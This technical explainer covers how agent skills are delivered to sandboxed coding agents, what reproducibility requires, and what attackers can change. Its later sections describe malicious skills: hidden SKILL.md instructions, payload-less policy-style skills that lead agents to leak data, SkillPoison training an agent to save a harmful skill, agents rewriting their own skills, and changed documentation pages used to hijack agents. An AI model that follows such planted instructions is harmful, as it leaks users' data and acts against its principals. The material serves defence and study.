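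The best general approach is to have the harness copy the skill into the sandbox, because this works for any skill and keeps the reviewed script intact. MCP is then only the source of the files, and the agent uses an ordinary copy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's hosted registries already work this way, putting the whole skill in the container before the model needs it.

A harness outside the sandbox can fetch a skill's files from the MCP server and pass them into the sandbox, so the sandbox needs a network route to the server only if the harness runs inside it.

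### How much authority the skill's text gets

A skill's instructions can conflict with the developer's rules or the user's request. When they do, the model's response depends partly on where the harness puts the skill's text and what information it gives the model about that text.

| Design | Treatment of the skill's text |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's API | Name and description in the system prompt; Claude reads the rest from a file |
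| OpenAI's Responses API | User input, with the same priority as the user's other instructions |
| MCP Skills extension, late draft | Untrusted input |
| Agent configuration | Written by whoever configures the agent |

In Anthropic's API, someone who uploads a new version of review-pr can put a description of up to 1,024 characters in the system prompt of every product that uses the latest version. Models generally give the system prompt more weight than the user's messages. Anthropic rejects descriptions that contain XML tags, which developers often use to mark the parts of a prompt. This presumably makes it harder to disguise a description as a separate section of the system prompt, but a description can still contain a harmful instruction in ordinary sentences.

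OpenAI gives the description a lower priority, equal to that of the user's messages. If the developer's system prompt forbids the agent to approve pull requests and the review-pr skill tells it to approve small ones, the agent should follow the system prompt. If the user asks for a full review and the skill says to skip the tests, it is harder to predict which instruction the agent will follow.

A stranger's text still has a lot of authority when it is given user priority, because an agent's main job is to do what its user asks. OpenAI tells developers to treat skills as "privileged code and instructions" and to inspect them before use. It also advises against letting the public attach any skill from an open catalogue. A developer should choose the skills, limit each to one part of the product and require approval for actions with serious effects.

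The MCP draft gives skills the least trust by default, which is reasonable because a server's operator may be a company the user knows only by name. But a harness can't treat a skill purely as data, as it might treat a web page the agent is summarising, because a skill is useless unless the model follows it. The draft instead limits what the harness does with the skill. The harness should show which server the skill came from, and the skill can't override the user's own policies.

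Under the draft's rule on local execution, a harness must not run a served skill's hooks (commands that run automatically at certain moments) or the shell commands in its front matter until the user has approved that skill. Otherwise a server could run a program on the user's machine just by listing a skill.

The rule doesn't cover commands that the model decides to run. Suppose the served review-pr contains no hooks, but its instructions tell the agent to upload the changed files to an outside address "for formatting". The harness complies with the rule because it runs nothing itself, but the model may still follow the instruction. Arcade argues that the system should check permissions on every tool call, whatever text prompted it. Arcade sells such checks, but the argument is sound. The upload would fail in Anthropic's container, which has no network, and the proxy in a Docker sandbox would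 block it unless the user had allowed that address.

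## What reproducibility requires of a delivered skill

A run is reproducible if someone can repeat it and get the same result. For an agent with a skill, that can mean four different things. Someone who calls a review with review-pr reproducible might be claiming any of these:

1. **The same skill bytes.** Both runs receive identical copies of SKILL.md, `review-rules.md` and `check-changes.sh`.
2. **The same programs.** Both sandboxes have the same versions of bash, jq and the harness.
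3. **The same choice of skill.** The harness uses the delivered review-pr, not another skill with that name.
4. **The same behaviour.** The model applies the skill in the same way and reaches the same verdict.

A skill can behave differently in two sandboxes even if its files are identical. The script in review-pr needs jq, so it stops in a sandbox that lacks it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) lists missing dependencies and timeouts among the reasons agents fail even with the correct skill. Mismatched versions of jq are harder to notice than a missing copy, because the script may run in both sandboxes but print different lists.

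Even if both sandboxes start from one image with the same jq, one of them may open a repository that has its own review-pr skill. Some harnesses would then switch to the repository's copy. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) avoided such collisions by deleting any existing skill directories from its test containers.

Skills with other names can also affect which skills the model loads. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of 84 tasks and the skills written for them. It passed 51.2% of the tasks when it chose which skills to load, but only 43.5% when the researchers added distracting skills to the list, even though the useful skills were still there. Reproducing the choice therefore requires the whole list of skills that the model saw.

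Even the same skill, chosen from the same list, can lead to two different reviews, because models don't respond identically each time.

### The argument for baking

The argument that baking a skill into the image is the most reproducible method has three premises: a digest fixes the bytes, rebuilding the image gives the same digest, and the same bytes give the same behaviour.

A digest fixes the bytes it covers. A baked image's digest covers jq and the harness as well as the skill, which is an advantage. An image volume's digest covers only the volume, so the team has to pin the agent's image too. Pinning both is as exact as pinning a baked image.

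But a digest doesn't keep the bytes available. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, looked for images that GitHub projects had published in 2023. They had the location and digest of 3,620 images but could download only 1,541. Anyone who needs one of the others has to rebuild it.

### How often a rebuild gives the same image

Malka and colleagues collected 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded in GitHub's automated workflows between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, they repeated each build in a fresh virtual machine. Where they still had the original image, they compared it with the rebuilt one, using a scanner to list the installed packages.

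| What had to match | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The build still succeeds | 3,836 of 5,298 builds (72%) |
| The whole image has the same hash | None |
| Every package has exactly the same version | 70 of 1,096 image pairs |
| Every package has the same major and minor version | 271 of 1,096 |
| Every package has the same major version | 406 of 1,096 |
| The same packages are present, in any version | 573 of 1,096 |

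In half of the pairs, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

Two years is a long time, but even an immediate rebuild usually gives a different digest. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories with at least five stars that had changed a Dockerfile in 2024. Solarin found a Dockerfile that would build in 1,123 of them, built each one twice from scratch with the same tools, and compared the digests:

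- 30 (2.7%) matched without any changes.
- 209 more (18.6%) matched once Solarin set the timestamps to the date of the Git commit.
- 884 (78.7%) still differed.

System logs differed in 43% of the mismatched pairs that Solarin inspected, and caches or small databases in 37%.

Most users of review-pr don't need matching digests, since a new date in a log file changes the digest but not the review. The package comparison is closer to what matters, but its results are also poor. Neither study looked specifically at agent images, where a skill copied from a fixed Git commit is less likely to change than the base image or anything from a package server.

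Malka and colleagues also tested common advice, such as pinning versions and deleting temporary files. Following it was associated with better results, but it explained only about 12% of the variation in how many packages kept their exact version. The researchers suspect that other changes, such as updates to the base image, hide part of the effect. A Dockerfile for review-pr can at least avoid the package server and fix the base image:

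```
FROM docker/sandbox-templates:claude-code@sha256:<base-digest>
COPY --from=ghcr.io/jqlang/jq@sha256:<jq-digest> /jq /usr/local/bin/jq
COPY --chown=agent review-pr /home/agent/.claude/skills/review-pr
```

If the skill's folder comes from a known commit, every input is now fixed. To also get the same digest, the team has to fix the timestamps as Solarin did, by setting `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` and turning on the build tool's `rewrite-timestamp` option. The team should still keep the finished image, since the two images this build depends on could disappear from their registries.

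### The same bytes, but a different result

The weakest premise is that the same bytes give the same behaviour. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models, each in two harnesses, on 500 real software problems, and ran every configuration ten times. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of a configuration's ten runs.

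Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the likeliest token. One model's score at that setting ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The software that serves a model groups requests into batches and rounds numbers in slightly different ways, which can occasionally change a token. The agent then builds on that token, and many runs diverged within the first few percent of their text. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (November 2026) still lists batching as a source of variation.

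The size of the effect depends on the task. *MemCode* (2026) reports that the scores from six runs of a question-answering system at temperature zero differed by only 0.84 points over 1,540 questions. A review in which the agent runs commands and reads many files is probably more like the coding problems.

An average also doesn't show how unreliable a single attempt can be. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of the problems on a typical run. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. So a repeated review can reach a different verdict even if the team delivered review-pr perfectly. The team can realistically claim the same behaviour only in terms of success rates over many runs.

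Baking a skill into the image therefore only partly deserves its reputation for reproducibility. Starting a stored image by its digest reliably gives the same skill and programs. Rebuilding from the Dockerfile alone does not reliably do so, and neither the image nor the Dockerfile controls what the repository contains or what the model does.

### Two runs a week apart

On a Monday, a team uses `review-pr` on a pull request. On Wednesday, a colleague adds a line to `review-rules.md` that requires a test for every bug fix, then publishes the change through the team's delivery method, such as a rebuild or an upload. The following Monday, someone repeats the review in a new sandbox. The table shows which rules the second run uses, and whether pinning the skill also pins the programs around it.

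| Delivery method | With a tag, "latest" or no version | With the first run's version pinned | Does the pin also fix the programs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baked image | New rules, unless the machine reuses its old image | Old rules | Yes |
| Copy from the host at each start | New rules | Old rules, if the user checks out the old commit first | No |
| Version 3 kit from Git | New rules | Old rules | Only jq, and only if the kit names its image by digest |
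| Image volume | Old or new rules, depending on what the machine has stored | Old rules | No, they are in the agent's image |
| Docker's shared store | New rules | Old rules only if someone puts the old files back | No |
| Anthropic's registry | New rules | Old rules | No |
| OpenAI's registry | Old rules until the team changes the default; new rules with `latest` | Old rules | No |
| MCP server | New rules | A mismatch with the saved digest, unless the harness kept the old files | No |

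Without a pin, the team could run the same command on both Mondays and get different rules. Most methods give the old rules when pinned. The MCP server is an exception because a saved digest can show that a file has changed, but nobody can recover the old file from it.

The drawback of pinning is that the second review ignores the new rule about tests. This is right for an experiment, but the team's daily reviews should follow the new rule, so somebody has to update the pin, preferably in a commit that colleagues can check.

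### How much can one edit change?

A skill can change within a week. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the history of 7,959 skill files on GitHub and found that at least 40% had more than one version. Among those, the typical gap between versions was under three days.

The researchers then measured what such edits do. They built 80 sandbox tasks around rules that maintainers had really added, such as an instruction to run a certain command. Four agents attempted each task with the old and the new version of the skill. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took the action that the new rule required:

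| Agent's model | Old skill | New skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 42% | 62% |
| Devstral Small | 44% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 81% |

Suppose a researcher tests Sonnet one Monday and Devstral the next, and somebody updates the skill in between. Devstral appears to win, 80% to 62%. When both models use the new version of the skill, they score almost the same, and when both use the old version, Sonnet leads by 18 points. Unless the researcher recorded the skill's version, readers can't tell that the update produced Devstral's lead.

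These figures exaggerate what an average edit does in ordinary work. The new rule applied in all the tasks, but Wang and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of later changes in the same area needed it. Taking the right action also doesn't guarantee a correct result. Human judges who didn't know which version an agent had used found that correct results rose by 10 points on average across three of the agents. The rise for Sonnet alone was 6 points, which could be chance. About half of the gain in required actions remained when agents had to open the skill themselves. Even so, effects of this size could easily reverse the order of two models that are a few points apart.

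### With and without a skill

Most experiments compare results with a skill to results without one. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 87 tasks from eight fields, including science, finance and software. Each task comes with a container, skills written by people, and automatic tests of the result. The study tested 18 combinations of model and harness, and each combination normally attempted each task three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains for individual combinations ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

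*SWE-Skills-Bench* found that skills gave almost no benefit on average. Han and colleagues paired each of 98 public software skills with a real repository at a fixed commit. They wrote ten requirements per skill and had agents attempt each requirement with and without the skill, using four combinations of model and harness. Over 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of tests passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it. They detected no effect for 92 skills, but one skill raised the share of tests passed by 17.7 points and another lowered it by 17.0.

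Task selection probably explains much of the difference. *SkillsBench* rejected tasks on which skills had no measurable effect, and Liu and colleagues point out that some of its skills nearly spell out the solution. *SWE-Skills-Bench* started from public skills, many of which describe things the models already do. A team that writes its own review rules may be closer to *SkillsBench*, since no model can guess those rules.

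The harness also changes the result, even with the same skill and model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran the SkillsBench tasks with three models in three harnesses. GPT-5.5 gained 11.9 points from the skills in Codex and 19.5 in OpenCode. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others.

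Some of those reversals must be chance, because each combination had only three attempts per task, but one looks real. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex solved an exam-scheduling task on all three attempts without skills, and ran out of time on all three with them. The skills recommended a demanding optimisation method, and the agent struggled to get it working in the one failed run that the researchers describe in detail.

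Han and colleagues found that 40 of their 98 skills switched between helping and hurting when they moved one model from Codex to Claude Code. They ran each requirement only once per condition, so noise could explain many of these switches.

Benchmarks also change between versions. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used 87 SkillsBench tasks, only 79 of which were among the 86 used in an earlier study. Some of the shared tasks had new instructions, skills or containers, so the paper warns that the scores are "not directly comparable". In June, *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) described *SWE-Skills-Bench* as having 49 skills, half its present number. A benchmark's name alone therefore doesn't identify which skills the agents had.

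### What a lock file adds

A lock file records exactly what an installer fetched, so that a colleague can check it or install it again. The `skills` program from Vercel, a web-hosting company, installs skills from GitHub and writes a file called `skills-lock.json` in the project. petr-korobeinikov, in *npx-skills*, lists the fields for each skill. An entry for review-pr would look like this:

```
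"review-pr": {
  "source": "my-team/skills",
  "sourceType": "github",
  "skillPath": "<path in the repository>",
  "computedHash": "<hash>"
}
```

The hash is a SHA-256 of the folder's contents, according to the source code of *skill 0.7.0*, a Rust package that uses the same lock file. On the second Monday, the team could use the hash to prove that review-pr had changed. But the entry doesn't record a commit, so they would have to search the Git history for the old files unless they had also committed the installed folder.

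skillup's *Lock File* describes a format that does include the commit:

```
"my-team/skills": {
  "skills": ["review-pr"],
  "source": "branch",
  "branch": "main",
  "commit": "<commit>"
}
```

`skillup sync` installs from that commit even if `main` has newer ones. A commit is enough to find the old files, and a separate hash lets the installer check that they arrived intact. ski, a very small project, checks each skill against its recorded hash before writing it to disk. gskill keeps the user's request in one file and the exact versions it chose in another. Its `--frozen-lockfile` option installs the recorded versions.

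The lock file itself needs a backup. Vercel's program keeps a separate lock file for skills that a user installs for every project. According to *lock files*, a guide to that format, the current version wipes lock files in older formats when it reads them, so users have to reinstall their skills. The reinstalled skills may be newer versions than those the lost file recorded.

A lock file for skills also leaves out the programs they use. Suppose the team has moved `check-changes.sh` to an MCP server, so that the agent calls it as a tool. An update to the server could then change the review while the skill's hash stayed the same. In *Distributing MCP Servers With OCI To Power Agent Skills*, Docker engineer House treats such servers as dependencies of the skill. House uses a tool that replaces each server's tag with a digest and stores the list as one OCI artifact. Some settings can be left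 blank for the user to fill in, so two people with the same artifact may still need to compare their settings.

### What to record about each run

A lock file describes what someone meant to install. A run log has to show what the agent actually had and did. For someone else to repeat a review, the log should contain:

- **The skill:** its source, its commit or version ID, a hash of the folder inside the sandbox, and preferably a copy of the files.
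- **The programs:** the digest of the sandbox's image, any kits or volumes, the versions of anything installed later, and the network rules.
- **The choice:** every skill that the harness offered, with its description and path, and the path of the SKILL.md that the model opened.
- **The model and the task:** the exact model version, settings such as temperature, the harness's version, the full prompt and the commit under review.
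- **The results:** the outcome of every run, including failures and timeouts.

The log should also include the text that the model received from the skill's files, because a hash of a file doesn't show how much of it the model saw. In the sandbox that Wang and colleagues used, agents saw only the first and last 2,000 characters of any command's output. When two of the agents opened a new version of a skill themselves, the rule added in that version was visible in only about 70% of their reads.

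In a Docker sandbox with Claude Code, these commands record the skill's hash and the version of jq:

```
cd /home/agent/.claude/skills/review-pr
find . -type f -print0 | LC_ALL=C sort -z | xargs -0 sha256sum | sha256sum
jq --version
```

The long command hashes each file, then hashes the resulting list, so a change to any file's name or contents changes the final hash. The hash doesn't cover permissions, so a copy of `check-changes.sh` that has lost its execute permission would produce the same hash. If the agent can write to the folder, the team should run the commands before the review starts and again when it ends.

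## What each method lets an attacker change

Two sandboxes with the same hash for review-pr received the same files, but a matching hash doesn't show that the files are safe. Anyone choosing a delivery method therefore also needs to know who could alter the skill, and when.

Here, a method's attack surface means the parties and pathways that can change what the agent reads or runs. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) calls these two routes, reading and running, the instruction channel and the code channel. With review-pr, the agent reads `SKILL.md` and `review-rules.md` and runs `check-changes.sh` and `jq`.

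### Seven positions an attacker could hold

1. The skill's author, or someone who has taken over the author's account.
2. The registry, meaning whoever runs the server that the method fetches from. This could be a container registry, a Git host or an MCP server.
3. A colleague who can upload to that server.
4. The image builder, who makes the image that the sandbox starts from.
5. A host process, meaning another program that runs under the user's account on the host.
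6. Another sandbox on the same machine.
7. The in-box agent itself, which may follow a harmful instruction in a web page or a code comment.

The table assumes that the team uses each method's default settings and pins nothing. Its entries mean:

- Live: the attacker can change the skill while a sandbox is running.
- Next: the attacker can change what later sandboxes receive.
- Own: the attacker can change only the copy in its own sandbox.
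- Programs: the attacker can change jq or the harness in later sandboxes, but not the skill.

| Method | Author | Registry | Colleague | Image builder | Host process | Another sandbox | Agent itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baked image | Next | Next | Next | Next | No | No | Own |
| Host copy | Next | No | No | Programs | Next | No | Own |
| Kit from Git | Next | Next | Next | Programs | No | No | Own |
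| Image volume | Next | Next | Next | Programs | No | No | No |
| Docker's shared store | Live | Live | Live | Programs | Live | No | No |
| Hosted registry | Next | Live | Next | Programs | No | No | Own |
| MCP server | Live | Live | Live | Programs | No | No | Own |

None of these methods protects against someone who controls the agent's image. That person could replace jq with a program that omits some files from its output, and the agent would not review those files, even though the skill's digest would still match. With a hosted registry, Anthropic or OpenAI builds the image and runs the container, so the company could change any file in it. A developer who uses the company's model already trusts the company to about the same degree.

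The skill's author can always reach the agent through the next version the team accepts, but the methods differ in what has to happen before a change arrives. Somebody has to rebuild a baked image, which gives the team a chance to look at the new version. If the author runs the MCP server, a change can arrive between two file reads in the same review. With Docker's shared store, the files change only when the user runs `sbx skills update`, but the update also reaches sandboxes that are already running.

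Host copying involves no server, so the registry and the colleague can't interfere. This holds only if the user wrote the skill. If the user downloaded it, the site it came from is also a registry, and anyone who can upload there is a possible attacker.

Host copies and Docker's store rely on ordinary files under the user's account, so any program the user runs can edit them. Docker Agent's staged directory is more exposed than the table suggests, because the sandbox mounts it and an edit would show up inside the sandbox at once. The "No" entries for a host process cover only files, and a hostile program on the laptop could probably use Docker's commands to change a local sandbox, whichever method the user chose.

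Other sandboxes can't change the shared store in its default mode, but that entry becomes "Live" if even one older sandbox has write access.

An agent can also damage its own skill. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Chen and colleagues in which malicious instructions led an agent to add code to a harmless skill during a run. Such a change normally disappears with the sandbox. OpenAI, for example, discards a hosted container's files, including its skills, when the container expires. But if a developer saves the altered sandbox as a template, new sandboxes created from it will contain the agent's change.

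Pinning an exact version turns most of the "Next" entries into "No", but it stops the image builder only if the team also pins the agent's image. Pinning also makes it harder to withdraw a bad skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious skill that recorded more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. The hosting platforms removed it within twelve hours of learning about it, but copies remained on mirror sites and users' machines because the skill format has no way to recall an installed copy. A baked image or a pinned volume would keep delivering such a skill until someone noticed, whereas an MCP server's operator can withdraw it from every agent that reads it live.

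The table omits two kinds of channel, the delivery step itself, as with the flaws in `docker cp` or a kit's install commands, and anything the skill fetches while it runs. In June 2026, according to Li and colleagues, researchers at Air Security got a skill with no malicious content into a community repository. Its instructions sent the agent to a documentation page that the researchers controlled and later changed. They gained control of more than 26,000 agents, and the skill's hash never changed. The same group scanned 142,836 published skills and found that one in eight relied on outside instructions that someone could change in this way.

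### How common malicious skills are

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026 and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Skills left |
| --- | --- |
| Collected | 98,380 |
| Scripts or instructions matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 |
| Behaved suspiciously in a container with fake credentials | 762 |
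| Two researchers independently judged the skill malicious | 157 |

That is 0.16% of the collection, and the true figure is probably higher because each container had only 60 seconds to run. The researchers also checked a sample of 413 candidates that the container tests hadn't confirmed, and found that 93% contained code that needed a trigger that didn't occur during the tests.

Most of the 157 skills were designed to collect data. In all, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without attempting to override the agent's other instructions, and many of these also collected credentials. Another 16 attempted to take over the agent's behaviour without downloading and running outside code, for example by forbidding it to ask the user for permission. Eight did both. The researchers counted 632 separate problems in the 157 skills, 84% of them in SKILL.md and fewer than 9% in scripts. Checking only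 `check-changes.sh` before installing a skill like review-pr would therefore miss most problems of this kind.

One actor published 85 of the 157 skills, or 54%. Each posed as a skill for a different brand, and all used the same template, which assured users that their credentials would stay private. The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

Another of the 157 was a near-copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill, with three added lines that made the agent run a "backup" script that sent the user's presentation to an outside server. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints the code of what appears to be the same skill. The server's address contains the name of SkillJect, a research project on attacking agents, so the skill may have been an experiment.

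Later counts vary. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills among 150,108 from seven registries, or 0.27%. Zhao and colleagues found 627 among 66,157 skills in ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, or 0.95%. Two publishers accounted for 88% of those 627. Without them, the ClawHub rate drops to about 0.11%, and the rate in the January study drops to about 0.07% without that study's largest actor. Such counts depend mostly on whether a mass publisher was active when the researchers took their snapshot.

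The July campaign shows that a low share of skills doesn't guarantee a low share of installations. Its installation count may be inflated, though, since Li and colleagues list fake popularity among the campaign's methods.

Most malicious skills don't look like attacks at first. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that 607 of 703 real examples required the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting an ordinary task. A genuine request to install jq looks much the same, which is a good reason to put jq in the image or the kit. The skill then doesn't need to install anything, so any attempt by the agent to do so is worth investigating.

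### Harm without malicious code

A skill doesn't need to contain harmful code if the agent can write that code itself. In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful goals as ordinary workplace rules, written in plain language with no scripts. They tested three harnesses with three models. In the most vulnerable combination, the agent leaked confidential data in 78% of attempts. In another test, the agent ran unauthorised commands in up to 67% of attempts.

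Two detection tools that caught nearly all of the more conventional attacks caught none of these skills in their original form. After the researchers refined the skills automatically, the best detection rate was 33%. The tests used GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7, so the success rates may not carry over to the strongest current models. Detection will probably remain difficult, because a rule that sounds like company policy may be genuine.

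Some agents write their own skills from tasks that went well, so an attacker can plant a harmful skill without touching any skill file. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) chose genuine, successful runs in which a behaviour was correct under certain conditions, and arranged for the agent to learn the behaviour without those conditions. For example, an agent reviewing code might correctly skip the tests for several documentation changes, then save a skill for skipping tests that isn't limited to documentation. The attack succeeded in about 96% of cases, although every run the agent learned from was correct and had passed its checks.

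The attacker in this study could choose which runs the agent learned from and attach notes to them. An outsider would rarely have that much access, but the result still matters for any team that lets agents save skills to a shared store. A skill produced by this attack would look normal, including its origin, because the team's own agent wrote it. Somebody should review agent-written skills as they would a colleague's changes.

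### "The agent is sandboxed, so an untrusted skill is harmless"

A sandbox limits the damage a malicious skill can do. Li and colleagues report that in December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL built a skill that posed as a GIF converter and ran real ransomware. In a Docker sandbox, it couldn't have encrypted documents that weren't shared with the sandbox. The July campaign collected SSH keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines, and a sandbox normally contains neither unless the user puts them there.

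But "harmless" is a strong word. For the conclusion to follow, all of these premises have to be true:

1. Nothing that the agent changes outlasts the sandbox.
2. The agent can't send private data out.
3. The agent can't misuse the user's credentials.
4. Nobody acts on what the agent produces.

**Writable workspaces.** An ordinary Docker sandbox can write to the user's real project, so a malicious skill could have the agent alter a build script that the user later runs on the host, without the sandbox's restrictions. The skill could also have the agent add instructions to `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which agents read at startup. Those instructions would affect later sessions that never load the skill, and deleting the skill wouldn't remove them.

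Settings files carry a similar risk. Check Point Research found that a project's settings could make Claude Code run commands at startup, before the user had said whether to trust the project. Anthropic has fixed that flaw, but it shows how a file written inside a sandbox could cause commands to run outside it. Clone mode helps if whoever brings the agent's changes into the real project reads them first.

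**Allowed domains.** A network rule applies to a whole site rather than to an account or page on it. If the rules let `check-changes.sh` reach GitHub, the agent may also be able to post private code publicly there. It could leak data through any approved site that accepts uploads or comments. Anthropic's hosted container has no network access, so a leak is much less likely there, provided that the developer's program doesn't automatically publish the agent's output.

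Docker's credential proxy stops a skill from stealing the GitHub token, but not from using it. An attacker who altered the review-pr skill could have the agent approve the attacker's own pull request, and GitHub would receive a valid request from the right account. Even with a read-only token, the agent could read any private repository the token covers.

An attacker who can edit a skill can influence the agent's output even if the sandbox has no network, credentials or writable folder. If someone adds a line to `review-rules.md` that exempts one folder from checking, a review agent may pass a dangerous change in that folder, and the team may merge it. Truong-Le and colleagues also mention Dependency Steering, an attack in which a skill leads a coding agent to recommend packages that the attacker chose, which the developer then installs on a real machine. Stronger isolation can't fix this,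 because the team runs the agent to get its output.

The argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. A sandbox limits the harm from an untrusted skill to what the sandbox can reach and what people do with the results. That is enough protection for trying an unknown skill on a copy of a public project and then discarding everything, but not for using the skill to choose which changes enter a product.

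### Signatures and the limits of a hash

Signatures, which show who approved a set of files, would help most against impersonation. In early 2026, a campaign on ClawHub used twelve accounts to publish at least 1,184 malicious skills, many with names similar to those of popular skills. The registry accepted uploads from any account more than a week old. Li and colleagues argue that signatures tied to verified publishers would stop lookalike names and make trusted skills harder to hijack. Users could also tell that the 85 brand skills in the January study didn't come from those brands.

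A valid signature from a stranger proves very little, however, and a signature doesn't cover what the skill fetches later. SafeDep, a security company, demonstrated this with a Python script that named a package but no version. The script was harmless when people reviewed it, but became dangerous once somebody published a malicious version of the package, even though the script's own hash stayed the same. Pinning the package as well as the skill prevents this.

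The Agent Skills format also has an optional `allowed-tools` field, where the author lists the tools a skill may use. Claude Code applies it when deciding whether to allow a tool, but Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores it, so a restriction that worked when tested in Claude Code may not apply in production with the SDK. Because the author writes the list, it is poor protection against a malicious author.

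### Human review

A person who knows what review-pr is for can spot an instruction that doesn't belong there, which a digest can't do and scanners do unreliably. But reviewers miss things too. The maintainers of the community repository reviewed Air Security's skill before merging it, but there was nothing malicious to find because the harmful page didn't exist yet. A reviewer should treat any link the agent has to follow as part of the skill, and either copy the page into `references` or remove the link.

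The front matter needs as much care as the instructions, because harmful text in a skill's name or description reaches the model at startup, even if the agent never uses the skill.

Reviewing a change is usually easier than reviewing a whole skill. The altered PowerPoint skill had 487 lines, and a reader could easily have missed the three that mattered, but a comparison with the original would have shown only those three. This favours methods that start from a Git repository, such as a kit or a baked image. A hosted registry accepts uploads from anyone with a suitable key, so the team has to add its own review step, for instance by giving the key only to an automated job that runs after colleagues have approved the change.

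### Scanners

A scanner reads a skill, and sometimes runs it, to judge whether it is malicious. The two figures that matter are how many malicious skills it catches and how many harmless ones it flags. The table combines three sets of tests. Truong-Le and colleagues used 140 skills, and Zhao and colleagues used 234. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,384 skills from collections not used to train the paper's own detectors. The false-alarm rates for the 234 skills are calculated from the accuracy and detection rates that Zhao and colleagues report. Where a scanner uses a language model, these rates are averages over five models.

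| Scanner | Skills in the test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, counting any alert | 140 | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 140 | 85% | 67% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, counting only serious alerts | 1,384 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | 234 | 92% | 69% |
| SkillFortify | 1,384 | 25% | 50% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 234 | 88% | 51% |
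| SkillSpector without one | 1,384 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Trained text classifier | 1,384 | 96% | 62% |
| Zhao and colleagues' scanner | 234 | 95% | 24% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' scanner | 140 | 85% | 8% |

The same scanner can look excellent in one test and useless in another, partly because of settings. Cisco's scanner raised at least one alert about most of the malicious skills in the smaller test, but few alerts in the larger test counted as serious. Results also depend on what the scanners are given. In the test with 1,384 skills, they received only each skill's main instruction text, so they could not have detected a harmful script.

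Scanners also tend to do best on their developers' own tests. MALSKILLS, the scanner that found the 400 malicious skills, had a false-alarm rate of 5% on its developers' collection and about 60% in the test by Zhao and colleagues, which used other language models. The text classifier flagged 9% of harmless skills when the training and test skills came from the same collections, and 62% when they didn't. So the last two rows of the table need some caution, because the developers tested their own scanners.

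Running a skill seems to help detect whether it is malicious. Using only the skill's content, the scanner built by Truong-Le and colleagues caught 68% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of 60 harmless ones. With a record of an agent trying the skill in a sandbox, it caught 79% and wrongly flagged five. Adding findings from fixed rules raised the detection rate to 85%. Each skill was run only once, for up to five minutes, so a malicious skill that waits for a particular user or date could still pass.

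One of the five false alarms was for a research tool that included a normal installation command in its instructions and used a key to log in to an outside service. Many useful skills do both, as do malicious ones.

Even an 8% false-alarm rate is high when few skills are malicious. Suppose a registry holds 10,000 skills and 16 are malicious, the rate in the January study. A scanner that performed as in the last row would catch about 14 of them and also flag about 830 harmless skills. The registry would need people to review the flagged skills. A team that uses only three outside skills can read all three and use the scanner's alerts to decide where to look hardest. A clean result shouldn't replace that reading, because every scanner that checked Air Security's skill passed it.

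### Read-only access and network limits

Read-only access protects a good skill from later changes. Chen and colleagues recommend it against attacks in which an agent rewrites its own skill, and it also stops one sandbox from altering a skill that another will read. It does not protect against a skill that was already malicious when it arrived. Li and colleagues suggest also mounting the agent's configuration files read-only, which would prevent a skill from planting settings for later sessions. An agent with administrator rights inside the sandbox may be able to undo file permissions, so the restriction should be set on the mount, outside the agent's control.

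Limiting a sandbox to the few domains a task needs would have disrupted many of the attacks researchers have found. Of the 157 skills in the January study, 118 downloaded and ran outside code. Most of those downloads would presumably have failed, unless the attacker kept the code on an approved site. The same limits would stop an agent from fetching a fake prerequisite or a changed documentation page.

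Network limits work best with methods that finish fetching before the agent starts, such as a baked image, a version 3 kit or an image volume, because the sandbox then needs no route to a package server or registry. They don't stop a rule that makes the agent overlook a bug, because that attack needs no connection.
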